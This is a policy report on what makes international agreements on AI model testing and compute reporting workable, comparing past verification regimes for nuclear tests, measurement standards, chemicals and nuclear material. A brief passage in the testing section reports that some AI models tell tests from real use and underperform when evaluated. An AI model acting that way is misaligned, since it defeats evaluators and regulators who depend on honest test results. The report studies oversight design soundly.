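# What makes multilateral agreements on AI testing and compute reporting implementable

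## What such an agreement has to settle

In a multilateral agreement on AI testing and compute reporting, several states, often together with the companies that build the models, agree to test advanced AI models in comparable ways, to report how much computing power goes into training them, or both. Governments took two steps towards such an agreement in the autumn of 2026. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The call is not binding and, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, leaves technical thresholds and any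 testing regime to later negotiation. On 9 November the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a longer text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Neither text mentions training compute, which appears instead in laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

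The case for coordinating across borders is that developers in one country often deploy their systems in others, so harm may fall far from where anyone could have prevented it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Firms can also move to wherever the rules are loosest. But Bengio and colleagues note that coordination also reduces national sovereignty, leaves less room to try out different rules, and requires long negotiations between governments that want different things. By the count they reproduce, nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States or China. Neither country signed in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed both as absent in September, along with Britain, France, Japan and India. Britain, France and Japan then signed in Paris.

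### Testing a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks such as school mathematics problems. In red-teaming, people look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Other evaluators give the model software tools and a long task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and see how far it gets.

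Governments run such tests because developers know things outsiders do not, such as what went wrong during development and how the model did on the company's own tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's job as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are.

A model's test score depends partly on who tests it. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. The techniques in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating many answers and keeping the best. An evaluator who uses none of these techniques will underestimate what a skilled user could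 get the model to do. The institute's staff cite research estimating that elicitation improves performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They also acknowledge that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

Two governments may agree on a model's test score and both be wrong about how dangerous it is, because even careful testers can misjudge how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models now distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when evaluated.

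### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, and it would take about 53,000 such chips a week to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

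A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter because more compute has tended to mean more capable models, which can do more harm. The developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The figure takes little effort to calculate, and the company that supplies the chips can check it without learning the developer's technical secrets. Evaluation comes second in Heim and Koessler's scheme, and its results, together with risk assessments, help determine what safeguards a developer must adopt.

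One objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a crude measure of risk. Heim and Koessler accept this, and also that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, but they expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Hooker, whose paper of the same year they dispute, thought thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Her view has since gained some support, because developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which is called inference-time scaling. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undercut thresholds that count only training compute. It weakens the case for using compute to measure danger more than the case for using it as an early sign of who is building a large system.

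### The working parts

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, outlines a compute-reporting system. A developer would notify its host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing capacity would check the notification before granting access. The system would at first cover only large training runs. The Board considers this technically feasible and leaves the politics aside. Much of the politics concerns who receives the notifications, because a system in which each government collects its own differs greatly from one in which an international body collects them all.

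An agreement on reporting or on testing has to settle seven things.

- What the parties measure. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, whereas a recital of the EU's AI Act also brings in fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. With tests, the parties have to say which abilities matter and which version of the model they mean, with its safeguards on or off.
- By which method. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard way of calculating training compute. For an evaluation, the method covers the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the rules for scoring an answer.
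- Who does the measuring. It could be the developer, a government institute, a private evaluator or an international team. If outsiders do it, somebody must also decide which outsiders are competent.
- Who receives the result. A developer in the EU's system has two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model meets or will meet the threshold, and must supply both its estimate and its method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An agreement among states needs a further rule on whether the receiving authority passes the figures on.
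- How the parties protect secrets. Developers want to guard their models, and evaluators their test questions, since a model that has trained on the questions will score too high. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that even the location or capacity of a data centre can give away strategic information.
- What happens when results conflict. Under the EU rules a developer may contest its model's classification but bears the burden of proof, as the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. Two states with two different results have no such authority above them unless they create one.
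- How the parties revise the method. Benchmarks stop being informative once every good model gets nearly everything right. For thresholds there are arguments in both directions: more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower them, and evidence that models above the line are harmless is a reason to raise them.

The parties need not write all of this into the treaty. They can leave the details to a technical committee, as long as they specify who sits on it and how it makes decisions.

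Verification, meaning how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement, draws on several of these parts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four methods: human auditors, software records that are hard to falsify, devices in or around the chips, and legal protection for employees who speak up. For any of these to work, the parties must first agree on what needs to be confirmed.

### What "implementable" means

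An agreement is implementable when the parties can carry it out as written. That means the procedures are fixed, someone runs them, and the parties accept the results. Parties can sign an agreement that does not meet these conditions. Whether they comply and whether the agreement reduces risk are separate questions.

The Paris Declaration leaves most of the practical details unsettled. The signatories agree to publish findings in a standardised format, but the text on Government.nl doesn't specify one. They agree to create a shared repository but don't say who will host it. They will publish what is "non-sensitive", but there is no rule for who decides what is sensitive. They commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so two signatories could comply fully while applying standards that nobody can compare. They also recognise a role for the International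 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) but assign it no task. The Network is a group of government testing bodies that was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. These gaps are not unusual in a declaration of intent, and later negotiators may fill them.

Critics have focused on a different weakness, that the text is voluntary. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau predicts that it will fail without regulators and people to do the follow-up. Staffing is part of implementation, but making the text binding would not make it easier to implement, because an official ordered to carry it out would still not know what to put in the repository.

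An agreement can be implementable and still be evaded. Even if every part of a reporting system works, a developer can rent computing capacity in a country that has not joined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board raises this workaround as an objection to checks that rely on where hardware is, and a reporting system with partial membership has the same gap. Conversely, governments can easily comply with an agreement so loose that almost any conduct satisfies it. Fixed procedures do help with compliance in one way, because without them an outsider cannot tell cheating from an honest difference over method.

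Even if every developer respects a compute threshold and reports accurately and on time, the parties may still miss a dangerous model that falls below it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could be dangerous.

### Two kinds of dispute

A procedure dispute is a disagreement about how to measure or test something. In late 2024, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave the same model the same school mathematics test, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams traced the gap to how their software extracted answers and to limits on answer length.

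An administration dispute is about who runs the system, pays for it, sees the data and decides on doubtful cases. Suppose a developer lets the testing institute in its home country examine an unreleased model, and the institute finds that the model can help an attacker break into power-grid software. A second government, whose citizens will use the model, asks for the full results. The first government refuses because the results would serve as instructions for an attack. Both governments accept the test and the score, but they disagree about who is entitled to see the full results, and a better testing method will not settle that.

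In practice, disputes about method overlap with disputes about access and about who is in charge. The three institutes found their error by exchanging code and output logs, which was easy because the model was openly available and the test questions were public. If the model had been secret and the questions confidential, they would have had to agree on access before they could settle their disagreement about method. A government that dislikes a result can also attack the method when it really objects to the people in charge.

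### What the evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence bear on these disputes, and none covers the whole question. Case studies of older treaties and standards regimes show how disputes unfolded and which arrangements ended them, but scholars tend to study regimes that survived, and none of those dealt with anything that changes as fast as AI. Theory suggests why states keep or neglect their agreements, and statistics on many treaties can test those explanations, though governments' preference for joining treaties they already meant to keep complicates the tests. Joint experiments are the most direct evidence on procedure because they show how far competent testers differ on one model and whether a shared protocol closes the gap. They show little about administration, since the score in the 2024 exercise had no consequences and no government had a reason to contest it. The legal and diplomatic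 record shows what parties wrote down and, where they publish it, what they then did, but for AI it covers only a few years and contains more about what parties wrote than what they did. Engineering studies address whether a check could work, what it would cost and how determined a cheat it could withstand. Experts disagree widely about hardware that could verify compliance between rival states, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. Even the optimistic estimates address only what engineers could build, so it remains unclear whether a government would let a rival's device into its data centres.

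## Case studies: how regimes settled rival measurement methods

In the last quarter of the twentieth century, governments had to agree on how to estimate the size of underground nuclear explosions, compare national standards of mass and voltage, test chemicals for toxicity, and identify traces of nerve agent. They settled each dispute in a different way. The nuclear dispute lasted longest, about sixteen years, and a measurement error led to an accusation of cheating.

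### Nuclear tests: two methods, both accepted

In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), better known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that from 31 March 1976 they would not test any weapon with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. Each country was to check on the other by "national technical means", in practice seismometers, most of them more than 2,000 kilometres from the explosion.

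The negotiators knew that such distant readings would need calibrating. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, the original protocol required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two explosions from every geologically distinct testing area. But this requirement took effect only on ratification, and the US Senate would not ratify, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The Senate's refusal therefore held back data that might have removed those doubts. In the meantime both governments declared that they would respect the limit.

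Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They measure the amplitude of the waves and convert it, with corrections for distance, into a magnitude m. Then they apply a formula that they have fitted to explosions of known yield:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants. Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b). Because the scale is logarithmic, a small fixed error in the magnitude multiplies the estimated yield by a fixed factor.

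American analysts knew the yields of US tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara, but of hardly any Soviet tests. So they calibrated the formula on Nevada and applied it to Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan. But Nevada lies in a geologically young region, where hot and possibly half-molten rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits P waves strongly. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the resulting offset at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, and its version of the formula includes a third term, a bias correction, to remove it.

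Suppose the offset is 0.35 and b is 0.75, a slope that later research found for Semipalatinsk. An analyst who leaves out the correction overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a Soviet test at exactly 150 kilotons appears to be about 440. The US government kept its own constants secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a formula for large Nevada explosions that amounts to a slope of 0.8. With that slope, the factor is 2.7 and the same legal test appears to be about 410 kilotons.

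The US government accepted in 1977 that it had to correct its seismic yield estimates for the rock under the test site. According to Evernden and Marsh, it chose a correction of 0.2 and never explained why, although the evidence for Semipalatinsk already pointed to at least 0.40. Evernden, a government geophysicist, and Marsh, a defence analyst, were both critics of the official position. The Office of Technology Assessment's account is milder but also suggests that the correction was too small. It says that panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger one and that the government raised its figure several times over a decade.

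The choice mattered a great deal. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. For that magnitude, Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula gives the following yields.

| Correction for the rock (magnitude units) | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the official US figure of 1977 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's own estimate | about 175 kilotons |

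Even the largest correction leaves the yield above the limit. Evernden and Marsh concede that the five biggest tests may each have somewhat exceeded 150 kilotons, though they think a slightly larger bias or a small error in the constants would explain the excess equally well. The constants do affect the estimates. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 with their own magnitudes and calibration. Their estimates for six of the largest explosions, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprints, range from 140 to 176 kilotons and average 153.

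In 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed, and its argument applies to any regime with a numerical limit. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. Such results would be expected if both countries were testing up to the limit, because random error will push the estimates for about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons above it. Random error also doesn't help a cheating government much, because the government can't predict which way the error will fall, and every oversized test adds to the chance that one of them will look like an unmistakable violation.

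Analysts commonly quoted a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lay between half and double the estimate. Combining independent methods narrows that range. If each of n methods is good to a factor of two, the combination is good to a factor of 2^(1/√n), which is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. But the difference in rock pushes every estimate the same way, and averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share. Removing it requires comparing the method with an explosion of known size.

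The unit was also somewhat vague. Both countries defined a kiloton as 10¹² calories but counted only energy released promptly, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no generally accepted definition of "prompt", though the effect was probably slight. Parties to a compute-reporting rule face a larger version of this problem when they decide whether fine-tuning counts as training.

#### The American alternative

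The Reagan administration wanted to measure on the spot. A hydrodynamic method works out the yield from the speed of the shock wave in the rock around the bomb. In the American version, called CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the weapon and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable as it spreads, and instruments on the surface record how fast the intact length shrinks. For a few milliseconds at most, the radius of the shock wave depends little on the type of rock and roughly follows an empirical formula:

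R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius in metres, t the time in milliseconds and W the yield in kilotons. Analysts look for the value of W that fits the recorded curve. Collecting the powers of W shows that the radius grows only as W^0.175, so the yield rises with nearly the sixth power of the radius. The drilling has to be precise because an error of one metre in the cable's position shifts an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50.

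Rock type also caused errors in CORRTEX estimates. The formula was based on the types of rock in which the United States had tested, and when analysts applied it to a small explosion in alluvium, a loose sediment, it gave on average about 60 per cent of the true yield. Official statements claimed accuracy to a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for explosions above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismology to be equally accurate once the Soviet site was calibrated. It also noted that CORRTEX required foreign staff and equipment at the test site for every explosion and could not detect a secret test elsewhere. It preferred to use CORRTEX for a few calibration explosions and then return to seismometers.

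The two methods were closer in accuracy than the politicians' quarrel suggested, but they required different amounts of access. The Soviet Union relied on seismology, which kept Americans away from its test shafts, and Soviet seismologists told American colleagues that they could estimate yields at their own site to within a factor of 1.2. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that past judgements about adequate verification had depended partly on how attractive people found the treaty and the monitoring system. It wrote that the United States had refused to ratify "ostensibly" because of verification. Even perfectly accurate seismic measurements would probably not have ended all the opposition.

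#### The joint experiment and the protocol

By then, seismologists had nearly reached agreement. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a later survey chapter, traces the argument back to the first talks on a complete test ban, which began in 1958. Governments later abandoned those talks, partly because they disagreed over the right magnitude formula. The chapter credits the seismologist Otto Nuttli with the decisive work on the size of the bias. Nuttli used Lg waves, which travel through the crust and so largely avoid the deep hot rock under Nevada. For Nevada explosions, the Lg magnitude exceeded the P-wave magnitude by 0.31 units, while at Semipalatinsk the two were almost equal. Together, his results implied a bias of about 0.35 units.

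The governments still needed evidence that both would accept. By December 1987 the Soviet Union had agreed to let American teams use CORRTEX on one or two of its explosions, and in 1988 the two countries carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists took hydrodynamic measurements of an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists did the same for a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

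Seismologists estimated the size of the Soviet explosion from a distance. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two kinds of wave and estimated 113 kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, independently found 113 to 117. According to the survey chapter, the experiment confirmed that the long-range estimates of the bias had been essentially right. This confirmation was not conclusive, because neither government had published the official yields when the chapter appeared, and the chapter's argument assumes that both explosions fell in the agreed range of 100 to 150 kilotons.

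One explosion couldn't calibrate a whole test site. Ringdal and Marshall found that P-wave magnitudes, relative to Lg waves, were about 0.15 units higher in the southwest of the Soviet site than in the northeast. With their slope of 0.9 for magnitude against the logarithm of yield, this is a difference of nearly 50 per cent in estimated yield. They calibrated their scale with a single Soviet explosion from 1965, for which they took a yield of 111 kilotons from published data on its crater and depth. If that figure was 10 per cent too low, all their other yield estimates were also 10 per cent too low.

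The new 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* let the country checking a test use the hydrodynamic method, the seismic method or both whenever the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons. Above 35 kilotons, that country could send inspectors to collect data on the conditions of the test, but above 50 it had to give up that right if it chose the hydrodynamic method. The protocol also moved seismic measurement closer to the tests, to three named stations inside each country, where Lg waves from a large test could be recorded clearly.

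Several provisions dealt with difficult cases in advance. In each of the first five years, if a country ran fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons, the other could still take hydrodynamic measurements of two of its largest tests, so that calibration data kept coming even if testing fell off. If the weapon sat in an unusual arrangement underground, which could spoil the hydrodynamic reading, the checking country could demand a second test in a standard arrangement for comparison. After announcing which methods it would use, the checking country could change them only if the testing country moved the test or raised the planned yield above 50 kilotons. A commission of the two countries set up a working group for every monitored test to decide the schedule.

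The two governments agreed to measure together thirteen years after signing the treaty, and it entered into force three years later, on 11 December 1990. The joint experiment probably helped, but relations between the governments were improving quickly in those years, which would have made almost any method easier to accept.

The protocol's section on verification rights does not rank either method above the other, so two honest measurements could still have fallen on opposite sides of 150 kilotons. The commission never had to resolve such a conflict. The new rights applied only to tests at least 200 days after entry into force, and the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, so American teams never used them at a Soviet site. The evidence that the two sides could work together comes more from the 1988 experiment than from routine practice.

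### Measurement standards: publishing the differences

Industrial countries have national metrology institutes that maintain their standards for units such as the kilogram, the volt and the kelvin. In the 1990s, a foreign regulator or customer might want a calibration certificate from their own country's institute, even if the manufacturer already had one from its own. For most quantities, no higher laboratory could settle a disagreement between two institutes, and neither institute was likely to declare its own standard inferior.

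On 14 October 1999, the directors of measurement institutes from 38 states signed a mutual recognition arrangement in Paris, under which each party accepts results from the others' laboratories. The directors signed as heads of technical institutes, so the text is an arrangement and not a treaty, and each institute remains responsible for its own measurements.

The arrangement depends on key comparisons. A pilot laboratory writes a protocol and circulates an object, such as a mass or a voltage standard, among the participating institutes. Each institute measures it and reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing any other institute's result. If a result looks odd, the pilot laboratory may ask the institute to check for numerical errors, but it must not reveal the size or direction of the discrepancy, so the institute can't adjust its value towards the others.

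From the results the experts calculate a reference value, written x_ref. The degree of equivalence of institute i is how far its result x_i lies from that value, stated with the uncertainty of the difference:

d_i = x_i − x_ref, with U(d_i) = 2u(d_i)

Here u is the standard uncertainty, roughly one standard deviation, and doubling it gives an interval with about 95 per cent confidence. When the reference value is a weighted mean of the participants' own independent results, u²(d_i) = u²(x_i) − u²(x_ref), with a minus sign because the institute's own result is part of the mean. Two institutes can also be compared directly by taking the difference x_i − x_j. If their errors are independent, the squared uncertainty of that difference is the sum of their squared uncertainties.

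In an example with invented figures, the reference value for an object is 10.000 grams, with a standard uncertainty of 0.001. Institute A reports 10.004 with an uncertainty of 0.002, and institute B reports 9.997 with an uncertainty of 0.003. A's degree of equivalence is +0.004 ± 0.0035, and B's is −0.003 ± 0.0057. B's result is only slightly closer to the reference value than A's, but it is consistent with that value because its uncertainty covers the difference. A's result is not consistent, and A has probably claimed more precision than it has.

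The arrangement sets no general pass mark. An institute with a large deviation can publish it, widen the uncertainty it claims, and go on issuing certificates that others recognise. The results go into a public database, along with the measurements each institute claims it can make and how precisely. Institutes from other regions review these claims, and every institute must run a quality system that its peers or an accreditation body has examined. A regulator can then check whether the difference between two countries' measurements is large enough to matter for, say, aircraft parts.

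The directors agreed on a text within a few years, initialling a draft in 1998 and signing the next year. Metrologists could move fast because they had been comparing standards under the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty, for over a century. They still lacked a common way of stating the results.

They still argue about the reference value. A weighted mean gives the most influence to whichever institute claims the smallest uncertainty, so one overconfident laboratory can distort it. Statisticians therefore check that the results are consistent before using a weighted mean, and may use a median if they are not. If a median makes no sense either, the arrangement allows the experts to omit the reference value and publish only the differences between pairs of institutes. In most fields the reference value is a consensus, so comparing the institutes will not reveal an error they all share, as the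 American seismologists who relied on Nevada did.

### Chemicals: one set of methods, inspected laboratories

In the 1970s many industrial countries began to require safety tests before a company could sell a new chemical. Their methods differed, so a company that sold in several countries might have to repeat an animal study because one regulator wanted different doses or a longer exposure. Regulators also had reason to distrust the laboratories. In the mid-1970s US officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large American contractor, had produced fraudulent and badly flawed toxicity studies that regulators had relied on.

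The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, dealt with both problems in a 1981 Council decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's Test Guidelines and Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, the other members must accept the data for their own assessments.

The Test Guidelines set the method. A guideline for a toxicity study may specify which species to use, how many animals to put in each group, how to choose the doses, how long to observe the animals and what to report. Good Laboratory Practice covers how the laboratory works. It requires a written plan before the study begins, a named director responsible for the study, archives of the raw data, and quality assurance staff who take no part in the study they check. A study must meet both standards to be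 accepted abroad, because a laboratory that follows the guideline can still lose its records, and good records do not help if every laboratory doses the animals differently.

The 1981 decision left open how a government would know that a foreign laboratory met the principles. The Council filled this gap in 1989. Each government must now run a programme that inspects laboratories on its territory and audits individual studies, and it must share the results with the others. A regulator that doubts a foreign study can ask that country's authorities to look into it. In effect, governments rely on each other's inspectors, and teams from other countries visit the national programmes to check whether they can be trusted. Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join on the same terms.

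Experts started on the guidelines in the late 1970s, so the common methods took about four years and the inspection system another eight. Chemical companies, which paid for the duplicate studies, had a strong interest in the result, and governments wanted to reduce animal testing.

The OECD system requires governments to accept each other's test data on chemicals but lets them draw their own conclusions. Two regulators can read the same study and disagree about whether to restrict the chemical, and each decides which studies to require. Common methods are also slow to change. The early guidelines included the classic test of acute oral toxicity, which looked for the dose that kills half the animals. The OECD withdrew it only in 2002, long after toxicologists and animal-welfare groups had begun to criticize it, and by then three alternatives that use fewer animals had taken its place. Taking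 twenty years to replace a method is tolerable for toxicity tests but far too slow for AI benchmarks, which developers may exhaust within a year or two.

### Chemical weapons: laboratories that have passed a blind test

Reporting a nerve agent in a sample may amount to accusing a state of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and entered into force in 1997. The accused government has a strong reason to try to discredit the laboratory, and no single national laboratory would be trusted by every government. The convention's verification annex therefore spreads the work over several laboratories, which must first prove their competence.

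The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, analyses samples on site where it can. When samples have to leave the site, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them. The inspected state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, so it can have its own analysis done. The OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands divides the material and sends it out with control samples, some containing a known chemical and others containing nothing of interest. The receiving laboratory isn't told which vial is which.

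A laboratory earns its designation through proficiency tests, in which all participants analyse the same prepared samples so that the organisers can compare their competence. The OPCW's samples contain small amounts of chemicals relevant to the convention, often mixed with distracting background material. Participants have fifteen days to report their findings and must support each identification with at least two analytical techniques. A laboratory loses marks for missing a chemical but fails outright for reporting one that isn't there, because in a real case a false positive could lead to a false accusation. To be designated, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and, over its last three tests, at least two A grades and nothing worse than a B. It must keep taking the tests and can lose its designation after a bad one.

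The Chemical Weapons Convention's network of designated laboratories took about nine years to build. Laboratories began practising together in 1989, in exercises that Finland organised while diplomats were still negotiating the convention. Official proficiency tests began in 1996, and the first laboratories were designated in 1998. Most member states still have no designated laboratory of their own, so they have to trust other countries' chemists.

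Reliable chemical analysis hasn't ended disputes over chemical weapons. In April 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, Russia's foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the samples. The OPCW's director-general replied that the laboratory had detected a precursor of BZ that the OPCW itself had put in a control sample as a quality check. The control had worked as intended, but to outsiders unfamiliar with the practice the result looked like suppressed evidence. Russia continued to dispute the case. Laboratories can identify the chemical in a sample but not who used it, and the OPCW's members have fought over that question by political means.

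### What each solution depended on

A single common method suited the OECD because experts could write down the whole procedure and expect it to stay useful for many years. The same is true of some AI tests, especially fixed sets of questions with fixed scoring rules. Elicitation is harder to standardise because a guideline that fixes the prompts and tools will become outdated as techniques improve. The OECD's rules on laboratory practice carry over more easily, since testers can be required to write a plan in advance and keep all raw outputs whichever test they use.

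Accepting both methods worked for the nuclear powers because the two measured the same physical quantity and a joint experiment showed how they related. There were also only two parties, which could settle details test by test. Training compute is the closest match among the things an AI agreement might cover. It is a single number, and two parties who estimate it differently can try both methods on a training run whose total they know. They would need to check for shared errors as well as scatter, because a rule that always omits the same part of the work will produce consistent figures that are too low.

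Designated laboratories suit questions with a definite answer that the organisers know and the laboratories don't. The OPCW, for example, can put a nerve agent's breakdown product into a vial. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour, which institutes could compete to find. Passing such a test would show that an institute can find planted behaviours. It is less certain that the institute would also find one that arose by accident, since the people who plant a behaviour choose what it looks like.

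Publishing measured differences is the easiest option politically because no party has to concede. But it requires every laboratory to measure the same unchanged object. If a developer updates its model partway through a comparison, the institutes are in effect testing different models. Even when the model stays fixed, the difference between two scores means little unless each institute also states its uncertainty, including the part that comes from its choice of prompts and tools.

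All four regimes had an easier task in one respect. They were measuring facts that didn't depend on the instruments, such as the yield of a nuclear explosion or the contents of a vial, so calibration could bring the disputing parties closer to the right answer. An AI evaluation score depends on both the model and the tester's effort. When two competent institutes get different scores for the same dangerous ability, the higher score shows the minimum the model can do, provided it doesn't result from a scoring error or leaked answers. No known procedure can determine how much higher a score a better tester could have obtained.

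## Case studies: how regimes settled who runs the system

Governments that accept a method of measurement may still refuse to let a particular inspector use it. In the 1960s West Germany and Italy already let inspectors count the uranium in their reactors, but they objected to letting a second group of inspectors, which might include Soviet citizens, count it again.

### Nuclear material: two inspectorates in one plant

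The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in bombs. Its checks, called safeguards, resemble an audit. Plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors count, weigh and sample the material to check them. Six West European countries founded their own nuclear community, Euratom, the same year, with its own inspectors. Krige (2015), in *Euratom and the IAEA*, describes Euratom's right of "self-inspection" as a burden on the IAEA for many years.

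The rival claims came into conflict in the negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which already had nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy refused. The dispute delayed the article on inspection for years, according to Bunn's *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). Bunn, one of the American negotiators, recalls that in 1966 the United States submitted a draft treaty with no inspection article.

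An official at the US arms control agency suggested a compromise in which Euratom's inspectors would be like a company's own bookkeepers, and the IAEA's would be like outside accountants who periodically check the bookkeepers' work. Bunn and a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, helped turn this into a draft. Neither delegation had permission to write it, so each told its own capital that the other side had proposed it. The treaty never names Euratom, but it let Euratom's members negotiate as a bloc by requiring countries to conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". This wording gave the IAEA a role but left the size of that role to be decided later.

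Both sides had leverage in the later talks. Euratom's members signed the NPT but held back ratification until they had terms they liked. The other side's leverage came from the NPT's rule that members may not supply nuclear fuel to non-nuclear countries unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. Fischer (2007), a former IAEA official, points out that the United States could not legally go on fuelling Belgian, Italian and West German reactors until those countries joined. The parties signed their agreement in April 1973, the Euratom states ratified the NPT in 1975, and the agreement took effect in 1977.

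In 1967, Japan and Euratom's non-nuclear members also objected that it was unfair to require safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy* (1977), from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The United States responded by opening its own civilian plants to the IAEA. These inspections could reveal nothing about American weapons, but they meant American nuclear firms might face some of the same inconvenience as their German and Japanese competitors.

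#### How the 1973 agreement divided the work

Under the agreement reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), Euratom does the bookkeeping. It collects the operators' reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly statement of changes in stock. Before an inspection, it also sends a list of the items to be checked so that the IAEA can decide by statistical sampling whether to attend. IAEA inspectors come at the same time as Euratom's and, where this is enough for their purpose, only watch. They can do more if the two organisations agreed to it beforehand, or if they find it essential and urgent and could not have foreseen the need.

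For each plant, the IAEA and Euratom agree on an estimate of the inspection effort, which is also the maximum under normal conditions. The IAEA must still make some independent measurements and observations, so it cannot simply accept Euratom's findings.

Each party pays its own expenses, but the IAEA pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other state. If Euratom considers a plant's design especially sensitive, IAEA staff have to study the documents on Euratom's premises.

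Euratom and the IAEA agreed to share inspections but left the final judgement to the IAEA. A joint Liaison Committee handles everyday disagreements, and unresolved disputes can go to five arbitrators. The exception is the most serious finding, that the IAEA cannot verify that all the material is still in peaceful use. If the IAEA's board of governors reaches that conclusion, Euratom can offer reassurance but cannot ask the arbitrators to overturn it.

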